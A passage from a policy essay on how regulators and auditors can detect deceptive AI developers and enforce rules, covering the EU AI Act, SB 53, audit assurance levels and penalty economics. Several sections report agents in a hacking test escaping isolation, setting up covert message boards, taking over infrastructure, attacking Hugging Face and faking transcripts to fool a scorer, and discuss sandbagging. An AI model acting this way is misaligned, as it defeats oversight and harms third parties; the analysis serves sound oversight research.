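*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions in November. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. These are good questions, but it is a little worrying that, four months after the Hugging Face attack, the regulator with the strongest powers in the field was still asking the companies how many incidents they had had.

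By then, the Commission appears to have done no more than ask questions. The same newsletter describes an open letter in which Pour Demain and two other groups urged EU leaders to follow up the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. The groups also called for enough capacity to verify what developers report about their computing power and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on the developers' own declarations. An evaluation takes time to prepare, and a badly prepared one might not hold up in court, so it is too early to call the office timid. That criticism will be harder to answer if the office still has not evaluated a model by late 2027.

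### Whether the Act covers an escape during testing

The AI Office's legal powers are also less certain than they look. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes while its developer is testing it. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, but LawAI shows that a lawyer could have made a fair case for not reporting it.

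Developers of the most advanced models must report "serious incidents". The Act defines these as events that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Legislators wrote this definition for finished AI products, before they added the rules on general-purpose models, and never adapted it. Only harm to property plausibly fits the Hugging Face attack, but property here seems to mean physical objects, and the attack damaged none.

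The Commission has tried to close this gap with guidelines. It interprets "serious incidents" to include serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model, such as a model copying itself out of a secure environment. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, has a similar provision. LawAI finds the Commission's reading persuasive, but neither the guidelines nor the Code binds a court.

The Act also applies most clearly to models on the EU market, and OpenAI's internal model was not on it. But the incident also involved agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on July 9, while the incident was under way. LawAI argues that Sol's involvement brings the incident within the Act, and that OpenAI then had to report on every model that played a significant part. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on the coincidental timing of Sol's release. If the next escape involves only internal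 models, the developer will have a stronger case for not reporting it.

OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident, in which its agents flooded a software registry with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials. An honest company might have concluded that the duty to report did not apply. When the duty is vague, the office hears most from cautious and candid companies, which it has the least reason to worry about.

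LawAI wants the AI Office to publish clearer guidelines that cover attacks by models and near misses. This would cost very little, and hiring even a few dozen more inspectors wouldn't solve the problem if developers can plausibly argue that the legal duty doesn't apply to them.

### California and other American enforcers

In California, the Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports under SB 53, and the Attorney General enforces the law. California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in November 2026, which suggests that the state is willing to act after a highly public failure. It would have much more trouble learning about a failure that the developer has not made public.

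Under SB 53, developers must report four categories of incident, and LawAI points out that three of them require physical harm. If a foreign government stole a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), the developer would have to report it under the category for theft only if someone died or was injured. The same condition applies when a developer loses control of a model. The category for catastrophic harm starts at 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

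The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. The developer has to report the deception only if it shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack faked records of what they had done, which seems like clear deception, but OpenAI could have argued that a fairly limited break-in did not show such an increase in risk. The company makes that judgment first, although it has the most to lose from reporting.

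Incident reports under SB 53 contain very little information. A developer must give the date, explain why the incident qualifies, state whether it involved internal use of the model, and add a "short and plain" description. The law gives the Office of Emergency Services no authority to demand a technical investigation or a follow-up report. Other state agencies, including the California Department of Justice, have general investigative powers that were not designed for AI incidents.

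Large developers must also send the office quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. These summaries need to cover only the assessments a developer chooses to carry out, so a negligent developer has less to report than a careful one, and its thin summary may look reassuring.

SB 53 also limits its reporting duty to incidents involving models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. It is not publicly known whether the internal model in the Hugging Face attack exceeded that threshold. Training methods keep getting more efficient, so dangerous models will probably fall below it soon.

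California could learn more from EU regulators than through its own law, SB 53. The EU AI Act allows those regulators to share incident information with their American counterparts, and OpenAI's report to the AI Office may contain much that SB 53 did not require. But California would depend on another government's willingness to share it.

New York's RAISE Act also provides for an oversight office. At the federal level, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued subpoenas to AI developers in 2026 under its general authority over unfair and deceptive business practices. With a subpoena, the FTC can obtain internal documents that a company never meant to publish, which helps in deception cases. But consumer protection law is not well suited to cases where a company has told its customers nothing false but has taken a reckless risk with other people's safety.

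### Proposals for stronger enforcers

California's Executive Order N-9-26 directs a state agency to work with the Office of Emergency Services on amendments, including a definition of reportable incidents that would cover a loss of control like the one at OpenAI. In response, LawAI has published detailed recommendations that would have the office investigate rather than only receive reports.

Under that plan, the office could demand records and testimony, order a developer to investigate particular questions, and examine the systems involved with help from outside experts. It could then publish its findings. Developers would have to keep evidence of an incident for five years. They would also have to report model escapes, thefts of unreleased weights and cyberattacks by models, even if no one was hurt. This would apply to all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, regardless of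 how much computing power was used to train them.

LawAI ranks its recommendations by priority, with the wider definition first, well ahead of the power to investigate. This order makes sense because an agency can't investigate an incident it never hears about. LawAI also prefers events that anyone can observe, such as a model getting around its developer's controls, to judgments about whether risk has materially increased. What a developer must report would then depend less on its own opinion, and an omission would be easier to prove.

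The plan would also give California's emergency services office a lot more to read. Developers would report near misses, send full quarterly risk reports instead of summaries, and have 24 hours to tell the office if a risk rose substantially above the level they had last reported. The office would need someone who could understand all this, including on weekends. Outside experts could help with an occasional investigation, but they are a poor substitute for permanent staff who remember what the same company reported last year. Without new technical staff, the office could receive much better reports and still be unable to tell when one is false.

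The plan would not require developers to get a license before training or releasing a model. The open letter to EU leaders is similar, since it mainly asks the Commission to use its existing powers more vigorously, but it also supports an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which Canada has proposed. A new body would have to find its experts among the same people Brussels is struggling to hire, so strengthening existing regulators may be more practical for the next few years.

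### How the enforcers compare

| Body | What it can require from a developer | Record by late 2026 | What it lacks most |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Information, access to models, corrective measures | Questions to more than 30 companies; follow-up questions to OpenAI and Anthropic | Technical staff |
| California Office of Emergency Services | Brief incident reports and summaries of risk assessments | Receives reports; is helping to review the law | Legal power to investigate |
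| California Attorney General | Evidence, under general powers of investigation | The state has sued OpenAI | Probably technical expertise |
| Federal Trade Commission | Answers to subpoenas on unfair or deceptive practices | Subpoenas to AI developers | A safety rule to enforce |
| UK AI Security Institute | Nothing without consent | Built a technical staff of about 90 by August 2025 | Legal powers |

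A larger budget would help the AI Office more than it would help the British institute or California's Office of Emergency Services. The AI Office already has legal powers that more staff could use, though it would also need freedom to pay them more and to hire outside the EU. The British institute would still need a developer's permission even if it doubled in size. California's legislature would have to change the law before an investigator at the Office of Emergency Services had much to do.

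## What it takes to detect a deceptive AI developer

Even a regulator with enough staff and strong legal powers would have to decide how deeply to investigate a developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how far people can rely on an audit's conclusions, including when the developer is trying to mislead the auditor. Brundage and colleagues designed the levels with private auditors in mind, but they also suit a government agency, because what auditors can find out depends mostly on their time, skill and access.

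### The four assurance levels

An AAL-1 audit takes a few weeks to a few months and covers one AI system. The auditors query several versions of the model much as a customer would, but can also read its written reasoning and switch off the filters that block dangerous requests. They run their own tests for dangerous abilities, read the documents the company gives them and interview a few key staff about who reports to whom. They can find abilities that standard tests bring out and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its paperwork, but they can't detect deliberate concealment, because they largely take the company's word for whatever they don't test.

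In the earlier example, three companies wrongly reported that a new model gives no meaningful help with biological weapons. An AAL-1 auditor with a good test might well discover that all three reports were wrong, which could be enough to stop a release. But the auditor would have little basis for telling which company's evaluators had designed a bad test, which company had cut its test short, and which had hidden its result.

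An AAL-2 audit takes months at least and covers the company's practices as well as its models. The auditors see samples of training and testing logs, records of how the company used its computing power, information on past incidents and the company's full argument that a model is safe. They interview staff in several departments and rerun some of the company's tests to confirm that it ran them as described. They also check that the model they examine is the one customers get.

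Brundage and colleagues expect AAL-2 to expose negligence, sloppiness and selective reporting of good results. It would probably catch the company that cut its test short, since the log would end early and somebody must have approved the launch. It might also catch a company that lied clumsily, if the auditors happened to rerun the test whose result it had hidden. But the auditors assume that the parts they sample are typical and that the company isn't actively deceiving them. A company that had doctored the log, or had run the damaging test on a system it never mentioned, would probably pass.

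AAL-3 removes most of the need for that trust. The lead auditor stays for years, brings in many subcontractors and can examine any system or decision. The auditors read internal messages about safety and review major decisions as the company makes them. They also do compute accounting, which means tracking how the company used its computing power. If thousands of chips were busy for a month on work that nobody can identify, the company may have trained a model in secret.

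At AAL-3, auditors should find most concealment. The company that hid its result would have to keep the real one out of every log and message the auditors can read. Auditors could still miss very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring software itself. Brundage and colleagues concede that someone who expects a company to exploit every chance to cheat would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high.

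AAL-4 is meant for deceptive developers. Several independently chosen teams have full access, inspect buildings at short notice and take apart samples of the hardware to look for tampering. The company keeps its logs in a form that reveals any later change, and whistleblowers can earn bounties for reporting hidden computing power. Many of these measures come from arms control. Brundage and colleagues think AAL-4 might one day be necessary to verify an agreement on AI between the United States and China.

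| Level | What auditors still take on trust | When it might be feasible, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Most of what the company tells them | Already in use |
| AAL-2 | That their samples are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving them | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | That nobody has a completely new way to evade the checks | Possibly late 2027 |

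The levels fit the three kinds of developer fairly well. Auditors at AAL-1 find some of an incompetent developer's mistakes, and at AAL-2 they find negligence, but a determined deceiver may go undetected at any level below AAL-4. The higher levels are for ruling deception out, and an agency would need AAL-4 to declare that a company had hidden nothing important. Regulators can still act on deception before AAL-4 exists, because catching a particular lie is much easier and might take only one email showing that the company lied about a test.

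Some of the methods that Brundage and colleagues recommend for countering selective disclosure are ordinary. Auditors can pick logs at random, compare a company's private documents with its public ones, and give employees a protected way to report problems. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditors can draw an unfavorable conclusion, as financial auditors do. None of this requires new technology, so a regulator with the right legal powers could start now.

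### Progress since January 2026

The nearest public example of an AAL-2 audit may be the August 2026 investigation of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, conducted it with help from another research group, Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and on conversations with nine OpenAI researchers. This was deep access, but the three investigators had only six days on site, and OpenAI chose which dates they would cover. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full investigation, including the causes in training, could take weeks or months.

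Mills (2026), in *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*, reports that OpenAI has since announced that four outside evaluators will monitor its systems during pre-release testing. The article is weak evidence because its headlines give two different counts of the incidents. If the report is accurate, the value of this monitoring will depend on what the evaluators are allowed to see and whether "pre-release testing" includes internal models like the one mainly responsible for the attack.

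The dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 assumed that significant investment would begin soon, and early 2027 now looks optimistic for AAL-3. Auditors at that level rely on continuous monitoring of the company's systems. In July 2026, OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to discover that its own agents were involved, and by then agents had gained administrator control of part of its infrastructure. An outside auditor could hardly have trusted monitoring software that ran on the same machines. Even if the tools are ready in 2027, the audits will take time to earn much confidence because much of their value comes from years of observation.

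### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

The attack grew out of ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can break into software through a specified flaw. OpenAI ran the test in an isolated environment and turned some safeguards off to measure the models' full abilities. The agents were not supposed to reach the internet or each other, but they could fetch software from Artifactory, a package store inside the research environment.

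Many of the agents had a task that could not be solved in the intended way. METR cites an estimate from ExploitGym's creators that this is true of 30 to 40 percent of the targets. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, noticed traces of other agents in Artifactory and began leaving messages there. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked.

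OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows that similar things had been happening for two months:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12–13 | Began leaving each other notes in Artifactory | |
| May 26 | Reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory | An internal team noticed messages and forbidden internet access at around this time |
| June 26–27 | Gained administrator control of Artifactory | Responders traced an alert to the test and found the message board; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
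| July 4–5 | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | Discovered the takeover, shut the system down and blocked the known flaws |
| July 7 | | Resumed its hacking tests |
| July 8–13 | Built a new message board, reached the internet through a new flaw and broke into Hugging Face | |
| July 19–20 | Broke into more of OpenAI's own systems | Followed up an alert, connected its agents to the attack and stopped the tests |

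How much an audit would have helped depends on its level. AAL-1 auditors would probably have missed all of this, because they examine a particular system from outside and the attack came mostly from a research model that few OpenAI employees used. AAL-2 auditors working in June might have found the message board in the logs, or heard about it from staff, if they had sampled the right test runs. AAL-3 auditors should have been able to review the decision to resume testing on July 7 when OpenAI made it.

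### What the three accounts show about fault

METR's investigation documents in great detail what the agents did, but it shows very little about whether OpenAI was careful, because the agreed scope excluded the company's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and the episodes in May. According to a footnote, several researchers told METR that these models had tended to set up unauthorized message boards since at least May. If OpenAI staff had recognized that tendency in June, it would be strong evidence that they should have expected trouble. The evidence would be much weaker if they recognized it only in August, while investigating the attack.

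OpenAI's account is better evidence of how careful the company was, since a company has little reason to invent facts that make it look bad. By June 27 its responders knew that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. But the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not recognize the message board's existence or significance, even after the takeover was discovered on July 5. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

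The decision to resume has a reasonable defense, but another escape attempt was easy to foresee, because agents had already reached the internet through Artifactory once and taken it over once. Before resuming, OpenAI had shut down the compromised system, taken away the agents' shared password and restricted what they could ask Artifactory to do. The agents then escaped through a different flaw that nobody had known about, but OpenAI didn't need to predict the particular flaw to expect another attempt.

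OpenAI also states that the guardrails on its public products would have identified the attack as unsafe. It had a good reason to turn off safeguards that would stop a model from showing its full hacking ability, but monitoring software that only alerts a person could have run without affecting the scores.

On this evidence, negligence seems a better description than incompetence. OpenAI had skilled responders, working alarms, and better monitoring that it was using elsewhere. But the failure to pass a warning up to the right people is more typical of a well-meaning but badly organized company, which gives some support to incompetence as well. An investigator would want to know who approved the restart on July 7 and what that person had read about the previous six weeks.

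The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* goes further, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleging that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. Ignoring a sign is very different from missing it, but the state doesn't have to choose between the two allegations yet. No court had ruled on these allegations by early December 2026.

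The state also alleges that OpenAI misled people by assuring the public that it ran these tests under strict control and constant oversight. The dates of those assurances matter because a company could have said this in April and been mistaken. The same statement would be much harder to defend in July, after employees had found that agents controlled part of the test environment, unless the person making it had not heard about the discovery.

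Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If both figures count the same kind of event, the public got a very incomplete picture, but the gap doesn't prove that OpenAI lied. OpenAI may have discovered some of the incidents after its public statements, or investigators may have used a broader definition. To show deception, the state would have to prove that OpenAI knew about the other incidents when it made those statements and gave the impression that 27 was the full count.

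The complaint and OpenAI's report also differ on how the company found out. According to the state, OpenAI claims it learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. In its own report, OpenAI says it followed up an internal alert on July 19, found evidence of its agents' involvement the next day and then informed Hugging Face. Hugging Face had announced a break-in on July 16 without naming OpenAI as the source, so both versions could be loose descriptions of the same events. Dated emails and alert records should settle the matter, and a regulator wouldn't need expertise in AI to read them.

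### When a model misleads its own developer

An AI company's safety report may be false because its model behaved differently when it recognized a test. This problem hardly exists among charities, whose accounts don't change when an auditor opens them. An AI model may refuse a dangerous request during a test that it would have answered for a customer, or score below its ability on a test of hacking skill, which researchers call sandbagging. A developer could then run a well-designed test, report the result accurately and still be wrong about its model.

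Developers discuss sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on tests, in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. AAL-2 auditors are supposed to look for it using their partial access to the model's internal workings. AAL-1 auditors mostly see the model's answers and written reasoning, so the same behavior could fool both them and the developer, and their agreement would then look like independent confirmation.

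Another problem is that agents faked records during the Hugging Face attack. They wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check whether they had solved the task in the permitted way, so some developed a method of appearing to run one command while running another. In one transcript, an agent seems to run a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST".

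METR found clear evidence of such tampering in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of those it reviewed. All the cases it found were small experiments, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the scorer, not people. METR could not rule out having missed subtler tampering. These findings matter for AAL-2 audits, which depend heavily on logs. An auditor who finds a false log would normally suspect an employee, but the model could also have falsified it. The tamper-evident logs proposed for AAL-4 would help against tampering by either, and there is a good case for introducing them earlier.

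Developers and auditors also use AI to read records that are too long for people. METR gave most of its analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. One of the attacking agents had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with an innocent-sounding description. The agent analyzing that transcript didn't make clear that the change was malicious or deceptive. METR noticed this error, but it expects that it missed others and can't rule out that its analysis agents lied. An executive who relies on similar summaries could repeat a false claim without knowing it.

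A deceptive developer can therefore blame the model for a result that its staff knew was wrong. A regulator can examine this excuse by asking when employees first suspected that the model recognized the test, what they did to check, and whether the published report mentioned their doubts. A developer that was honestly misled should have a record of investigating, or at least no record that its staff knew the result was wrong. If employees had discussed the problem for weeks and the company published the score without a warning, the excuse fails regardless of what the model did.

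### Whether outsiders can keep up

Skeptics about AI auditing argue that outsiders will always be behind the companies they check. Developers have the best-paid experts, and they use their strongest models internally before anyone else can. Their systems are also hard to inspect even with full cooperation. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes opaque models, a shortage of standard audit tools, and companies that keep poor logs and treat documentation as optional because the work moves so fast. When records are missing, auditors can't check a company's claims against them.

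METR's investigation supports some of this. Its staff could not question the main model involved, because OpenAI had shut it down after the attack. They didn't have time to read most of the transcripts themselves, and they depended on OpenAI for the data, the computing power and the model that did the reading. A regulator with compulsory powers could insist on more time and choose its own data, but it might still need the company's help to interpret that data.

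However, the developers' own staff may understand less than the skeptics assume. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75 percent of their new code. They quote an Anthropic employee who says that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." This narrows the gap between insiders and outsiders, but it is alarming that it does so because insiders understand less. Investigators also can't learn much from interviewing the person responsible for a test if an AI designed it and that person never looked at it closely.

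Bodkin and colleagues propose a remedy that works like an oral exam. An independent auditor picks an important piece of research, and the people responsible for it must explain, without help from AI, its design, how the code behaves and their conclusions. They don't have to explain why the model behaves as it does, since nobody in the field can do that well. If they can't show that they understand the work, development of that piece stops until they can. As of October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues knew of no published scheme for auditing frontier developers that made such understanding a condition for continuing.

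These exams are meant to keep people in control of automated research, but they should also help establish fault. Suppose a company's safety test had a serious flaw. If the evaluators can't explain how the test worked, they probably didn't understand it, and the company is incompetent or careless. If they can explain the flaw precisely and remember discussing it before publication, the investigator has learned that they knew about it. A well-coached liar could pretend not to understand, but might not want to if the penalty for not understanding were a halt to development.

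An investigator can expose many lies without matching the developer's expertise. Malcolm Sparrow's advice on health insurance fraud was to ask the patient whether the treatment took place, which takes no medical training. With an AI developer, the investigator can compare the company's logs, its employees' accounts and its public statements. California's lawyers, for example, didn't have to understand how the agents escaped to see the gap between 27 incidents and more than 80. The state served a subpoena on September 30 and filed its complaint less than seven weeks later.

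METR used a more technical version of the same idea to check whether it had all the relevant records. OpenAI had given it a copy of the agents' message board and, separately, the transcripts of individual agents. METR picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the point where an agent wrote each one. From this it estimated that it had a bit over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board. If OpenAI had removed a large share of the transcripts, many of the messages would have had no matching transcript. OpenAI supplied both sets of records and could in principle have edited them to match, but doing that consistently across tens of thousands of messages would have been a lot of work.

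Comparisons like these can show whether a company ran a test, when it stopped and who saw the result. They help much less with whether the test was any good, which still takes an expert to judge. They also depend on the company giving investigators at least one truthful record. OpenAI itself acknowledged the larger number of incidents. A company willing to lie under subpoena might have repeated the smaller number, but it would then have relied on every employee who knew about the other incidents staying quiet and on nobody finding the alerts.

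A deceptive company's safest course is to keep few records. The logs from thousands of agents are enormous, and a company can have ordinary reasons for deleting them after a few weeks. To compare records after an incident, a regulator therefore needs a rule already in place that specifies which records developers must keep and for how long.

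## How penalties and lawsuits work when cases are few

A small regulator can penalize only a few violations, so most of its effect has to come from companies that behave better because they fear being penalized. Economists usually analyze this using the framework in Becker's *Crime and punishment* (1968), which separates the chance of catching and convicting an offender, determined by government spending on police and courts, from the size of the punishment. A company that cares only about money multiplies that chance by the size of the penalty and compares the result with what it would gain by breaking the rule.

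A hypothetical developer with a yearly turnover of 20 billion (dollars or euros, as the difference hardly matters here) is considering skipping a safety test and estimates a 5 percent chance that a regulator will catch it. The EU AI Act caps fines for providers of general-purpose models at 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (European Commission, *Article 101*). SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*). An earlier version of the bill set the cap at $10 million, according to the California State Assembly analysis.

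| Law | Maximum fine | Expected cost at a 5% chance | Expected cost at a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 600 million | 30 million | 300 million |
| SB 53, one violation | 1 million | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| SB 53, earlier version | 10 million | 500,000 | 5 million |

Whether 30 million is a lot depends on what the company gains by skipping the test. If a new model would add 10 percent to its turnover, each week of delay costs about 38 million in sales. A week-long test could therefore cost more than the expected EU fine, even assuming that any fine is the maximum. Article 101 requires the Commission to consider the gravity and duration of the breach and to keep the fine proportionate, so a typical fine would probably be much lower.

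The EU could fix much of this by catching more violations, since doubling the chance of catching one doubles the expected fine. California couldn't, because even if it caught every violation, a $1 million penalty would equal only 26 minutes of this company's revenue. A developer might commit several violations at once, for example by publishing a false statement and failing to report an incident, but it would take 600 for the expected penalty to match the EU's.

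Another gap in SB 53 is that its ban on false statements about catastrophic risk covers all frontier developers, but its penalty clause covers only those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A smaller company that lies about a dangerous model breaks the law without risking a fine under that clause. The EU AI Act has fewer gaps. Article 101 applies its maximum fine of 3 percent of turnover even to companies that refuse to supply information or access, although Lawfare gives a lower maximum of 1 percent for those offenses. The higher maximum helps regulators catch deception, because a company with something to hide would otherwise do better to refuse access and pay the smaller fine.

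California can also use older laws, as it did when it sued OpenAI. According to Xinhua, the state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of its Unfair Competition Law, along with any profits from the alleged violations. At that rate, 400 violations would add up to $1 million, so the total depends heavily on how a court counts violations. If one misleading statement to 100,000 customers counted as 100,000 violations, the maximum penalty would be $250 million per defendant.

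### Costs other than the fine

A company caught breaking the rules loses more than the fine. Its executives spend months with lawyers, customers may leave, and documents disclosed in one case can lead to several others. Suppose all this costs the developer 2 percent of a year's turnover, or 400 million. At a 5 percent chance of being caught, that adds 20 million to the expected cost, 400 times the expected SB 53 fine. Most of the deterrent effect of California's law may therefore come from bad publicity.

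This should make regulators less worried about low fines, and it fits Scholz's finding that workplaces become safer after a penalty, whatever its size. But bad publicity is an unreliable punishment. Journalists will write about AI agents that break into another company, but few will cover a badly sampled test for biological weapons risk. A developer that reports its own mistake may also get worse publicity than one that hides it.

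Companies also have to guess how likely a regulator is to catch them. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model, and OpenAI denied the accusation. The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the law but could not confirm or deny any investigation. The office has good reasons for saying so little, but other developers can't tell whether anyone is looking into such complaints.

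### How common violations protect each other

A company's risk of punishment also depends on how many other companies break the rules. *When Brute Force Fails* (Kleiman, 2005), a study of crime control, describes how common offenses can "swamp" the enforcement system. As more people break a rule, each one's chance of punishment falls, and the low risk then keeps the number of offenses high.

Suppose ten AI developers answer to a regulator that can pursue two cases a year. The regulator knows which developers are cheating, but if more than two are, it picks two at random. The fine is four times what a company gains by cheating.

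| Developers cheating | Chance that each one pays a fine | Expected fine for every 1.00 gained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 100% | 4.00 |
| 4 | 50% | 2.00 |
| 8 | 25% | 1.00 |
| 9 | 22% | 0.89 |
| 10 | 20% | 0.80 |

Cheating is profitable only when more than eight of the ten firms cheat. If all ten comply, they will keep complying, because the first to cheat would certainly pay a fine four times its gain. But if all ten are cheating, a single firm that stopped would give up a gain of 1.00 to avoid an expected fine of 0.80, so they will all continue. The same firms under the same regulator could therefore stay in either state for years.

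Competition makes it easier to fall into the bad state. If pressure from rivals' shortcuts doubles a company's gain from cheating, the same fine is only twice that gain, and cheating becomes profitable when more than four firms do it.

A small increase in capacity can make a large difference. With three cases a year instead of two, each developer would face an expected fine of 1.20 even if all ten were cheating, so the bad state could not last. In *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009), Kleiman argues more generally that a temporary increase in capacity can reduce violations permanently. It may even reduce the number of punishments, because a convincing threat doesn't have to be carried out. This supports staffing a new regulator heavily at the start. The EU AI Office is doing roughly the opposite, since most of its extra posts should become available only in its first full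 year of enforcement.

The example assumes that the regulator knows who is cheating, which no AI regulator does. If this one noticed only one violation in five, a company that cheated while everyone else complied would face an expected fine of 0.80, less than the gain from cheating. With a fine of four times the gain, general compliance can last only if the regulator detects at least a quarter of violations. At the 5 percent chance in the earlier example, the fine would have to be 20 times the gain.

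### Announcing who comes first

The regulator can also escape the bad state with only two cases a year. It publishes a list ranking the developers from one to ten and promises to bring its cases against the highest-ranked firms that cheat. The first two firms are certain to be fined if they cheat, so they comply. The third and fourth can infer that the first two will comply and that both cases are therefore available to use against them, so they comply too. The same reasoning applies down to the tenth firm, so the regulator never has to bring a case.

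Real people don't reason that far ahead. *Making the Most of Limited Government Capacity* (Chassang, Del Carpio and Kapon, 2020) reports an experiment in which online volunteers played nearly this game, in groups of ten with two audits. Each player owed 100 points. The software prevented two players in each group from settling, and the others could settle early for between 80 and 92 points. In theory, nearly everyone who could settle should have done so once players knew their rank in line, but only 54 percent settled under that condition, compared with 48 percent when the audits were random. The figure rose to 67 percent when players could also watch their rank change as others settled. An AI developer has lawyers to do the reasoning, but the result suggests that a regulator should tell each company its exact rank.

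*Using Divide-and-Conquer to Improve Tax Collection* (Kapon, Del Carpio and Chassang, 2024) describes a larger test, run in 2021 with the city government of Jesús María, a fairly affluent district of Lima. It covered 13,432 property owners who were behind on their taxes. The city could take money directly from people's bank accounts, but only about 400 times a month. For one randomly chosen group, it used its usual method of threatening most people at once, waiting, and then going after the larger debts. In the other group, it gave the 400 highest-ranked debtors a firm deadline, on average about six weeks away. As people paid, it threatened the next people in the ranking.

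Over five months the city collected 9.2 percent more from the second group, or 7.5 percent more after a correction for a few large payments. It seized money about as often in both groups, 533 times in the second and 531 in the other, but sent the second group about a third as many notices and legal writs. This is good evidence that an agency can get more from the same number of hard cases by making fewer threats and carrying them out. However, debtors at the bottom of the list, who got no specific threat, became slightly less likely to pay.

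An AI regulator would have a harder time than Lima, which knew exactly who owed what. A public ranking of companies by name would also invite accusations of political targeting. Ranking violations would be safer. The regulator could, for instance, announce that its next case will be against the first developer it finds to have published a test result while leaving out a worse one. Boston's police used a similar approach with gangs in the 1990s, when they promised to concentrate on the next few killings, whoever committed them. Chassang and colleagues report that homicides fell significantly in cities that used this approach.

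Kleiman also pointed to a Hawaii program that gave people on probation a short, certain jail term for each failed drug test, but a later trial at four mainland sites found that this approach worked no better than ordinary probation. The success of quick and certain punishment seems to depend a good deal on who runs the program.

Incompetent developers are a more serious obstacle to this strategy, because no threat will make them comply. In Chassang and colleagues' theory, a threat works only on a share of firms equal to the regulator's capacity divided by the proportion of firms that can't comply. Suppose the regulator can pursue 20 percent of a large group, and 40 percent are too disorganized to follow the rule. The incompetent firms in the top half of the regulator's list will use up all its cases, so firms in the bottom half can break the rule without being pursued. A regulator should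 therefore deal with incompetence in a way that uses less of its capacity, and keep its full cases for companies that could have complied.

### The enforcement pyramid and its missing middle

In their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed the best-known scheme for enforcing rules with few severe penalties. They drew enforcement as a pyramid, with advice and persuasion at the wide base, where most cases end. If those fail, the regulator sends a warning letter, then imposes a civil penalty, then seeks a criminal one, and as a last resort suspends or revokes the company's license. It moves back down when the company cooperates. Companies take the advice seriously because they know penalties will follow if they ignore it, so the regulator rarely has to use the most severe ones.

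Without the middle steps, the threat at the top loses much of its force. The IRS has this problem with revocation, which it uses almost entirely on groups that stopped filing and rarely after an examination. TIGTA gives the yearly figures:

| Fiscal year | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic revocations | 35,868 | 57,922 | 59,378 | 66,267 | 56,932 |
| Revocations after examination | 94 | 53 | 141 | 87 | 44 |

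Over the five years, the IRS revoked 276,367 tax exemptions automatically and 419 after an examination. Automatic revocations rose by 59 percent from the first year to the last, which IRS lawyers attribute partly to the pandemic's effects on charities. Revocations after an examination fell by half over the same period.

Both kinds of revocation belong at the top of the pyramid, but the automatic kind falls on groups that forgot to file a form or no longer exist. Active groups can apply to regain their status, so the punishment is often milder than it sounds. The automatic rule does not affect a charity that files every year but pays its founder far too much.

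The law provides some middle steps for a charity like that, including the tax on overpaid insiders. But the IRS can rarely impose that tax without an examination first, and it has also sharply cut its compliance checks. The middle of its pyramid is missing mainly because the agency lacks the staff. An AI regulator could end up in the same position, with many small fines for missing documents and hardly any cases about faked tests.

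### Penalties too severe to use

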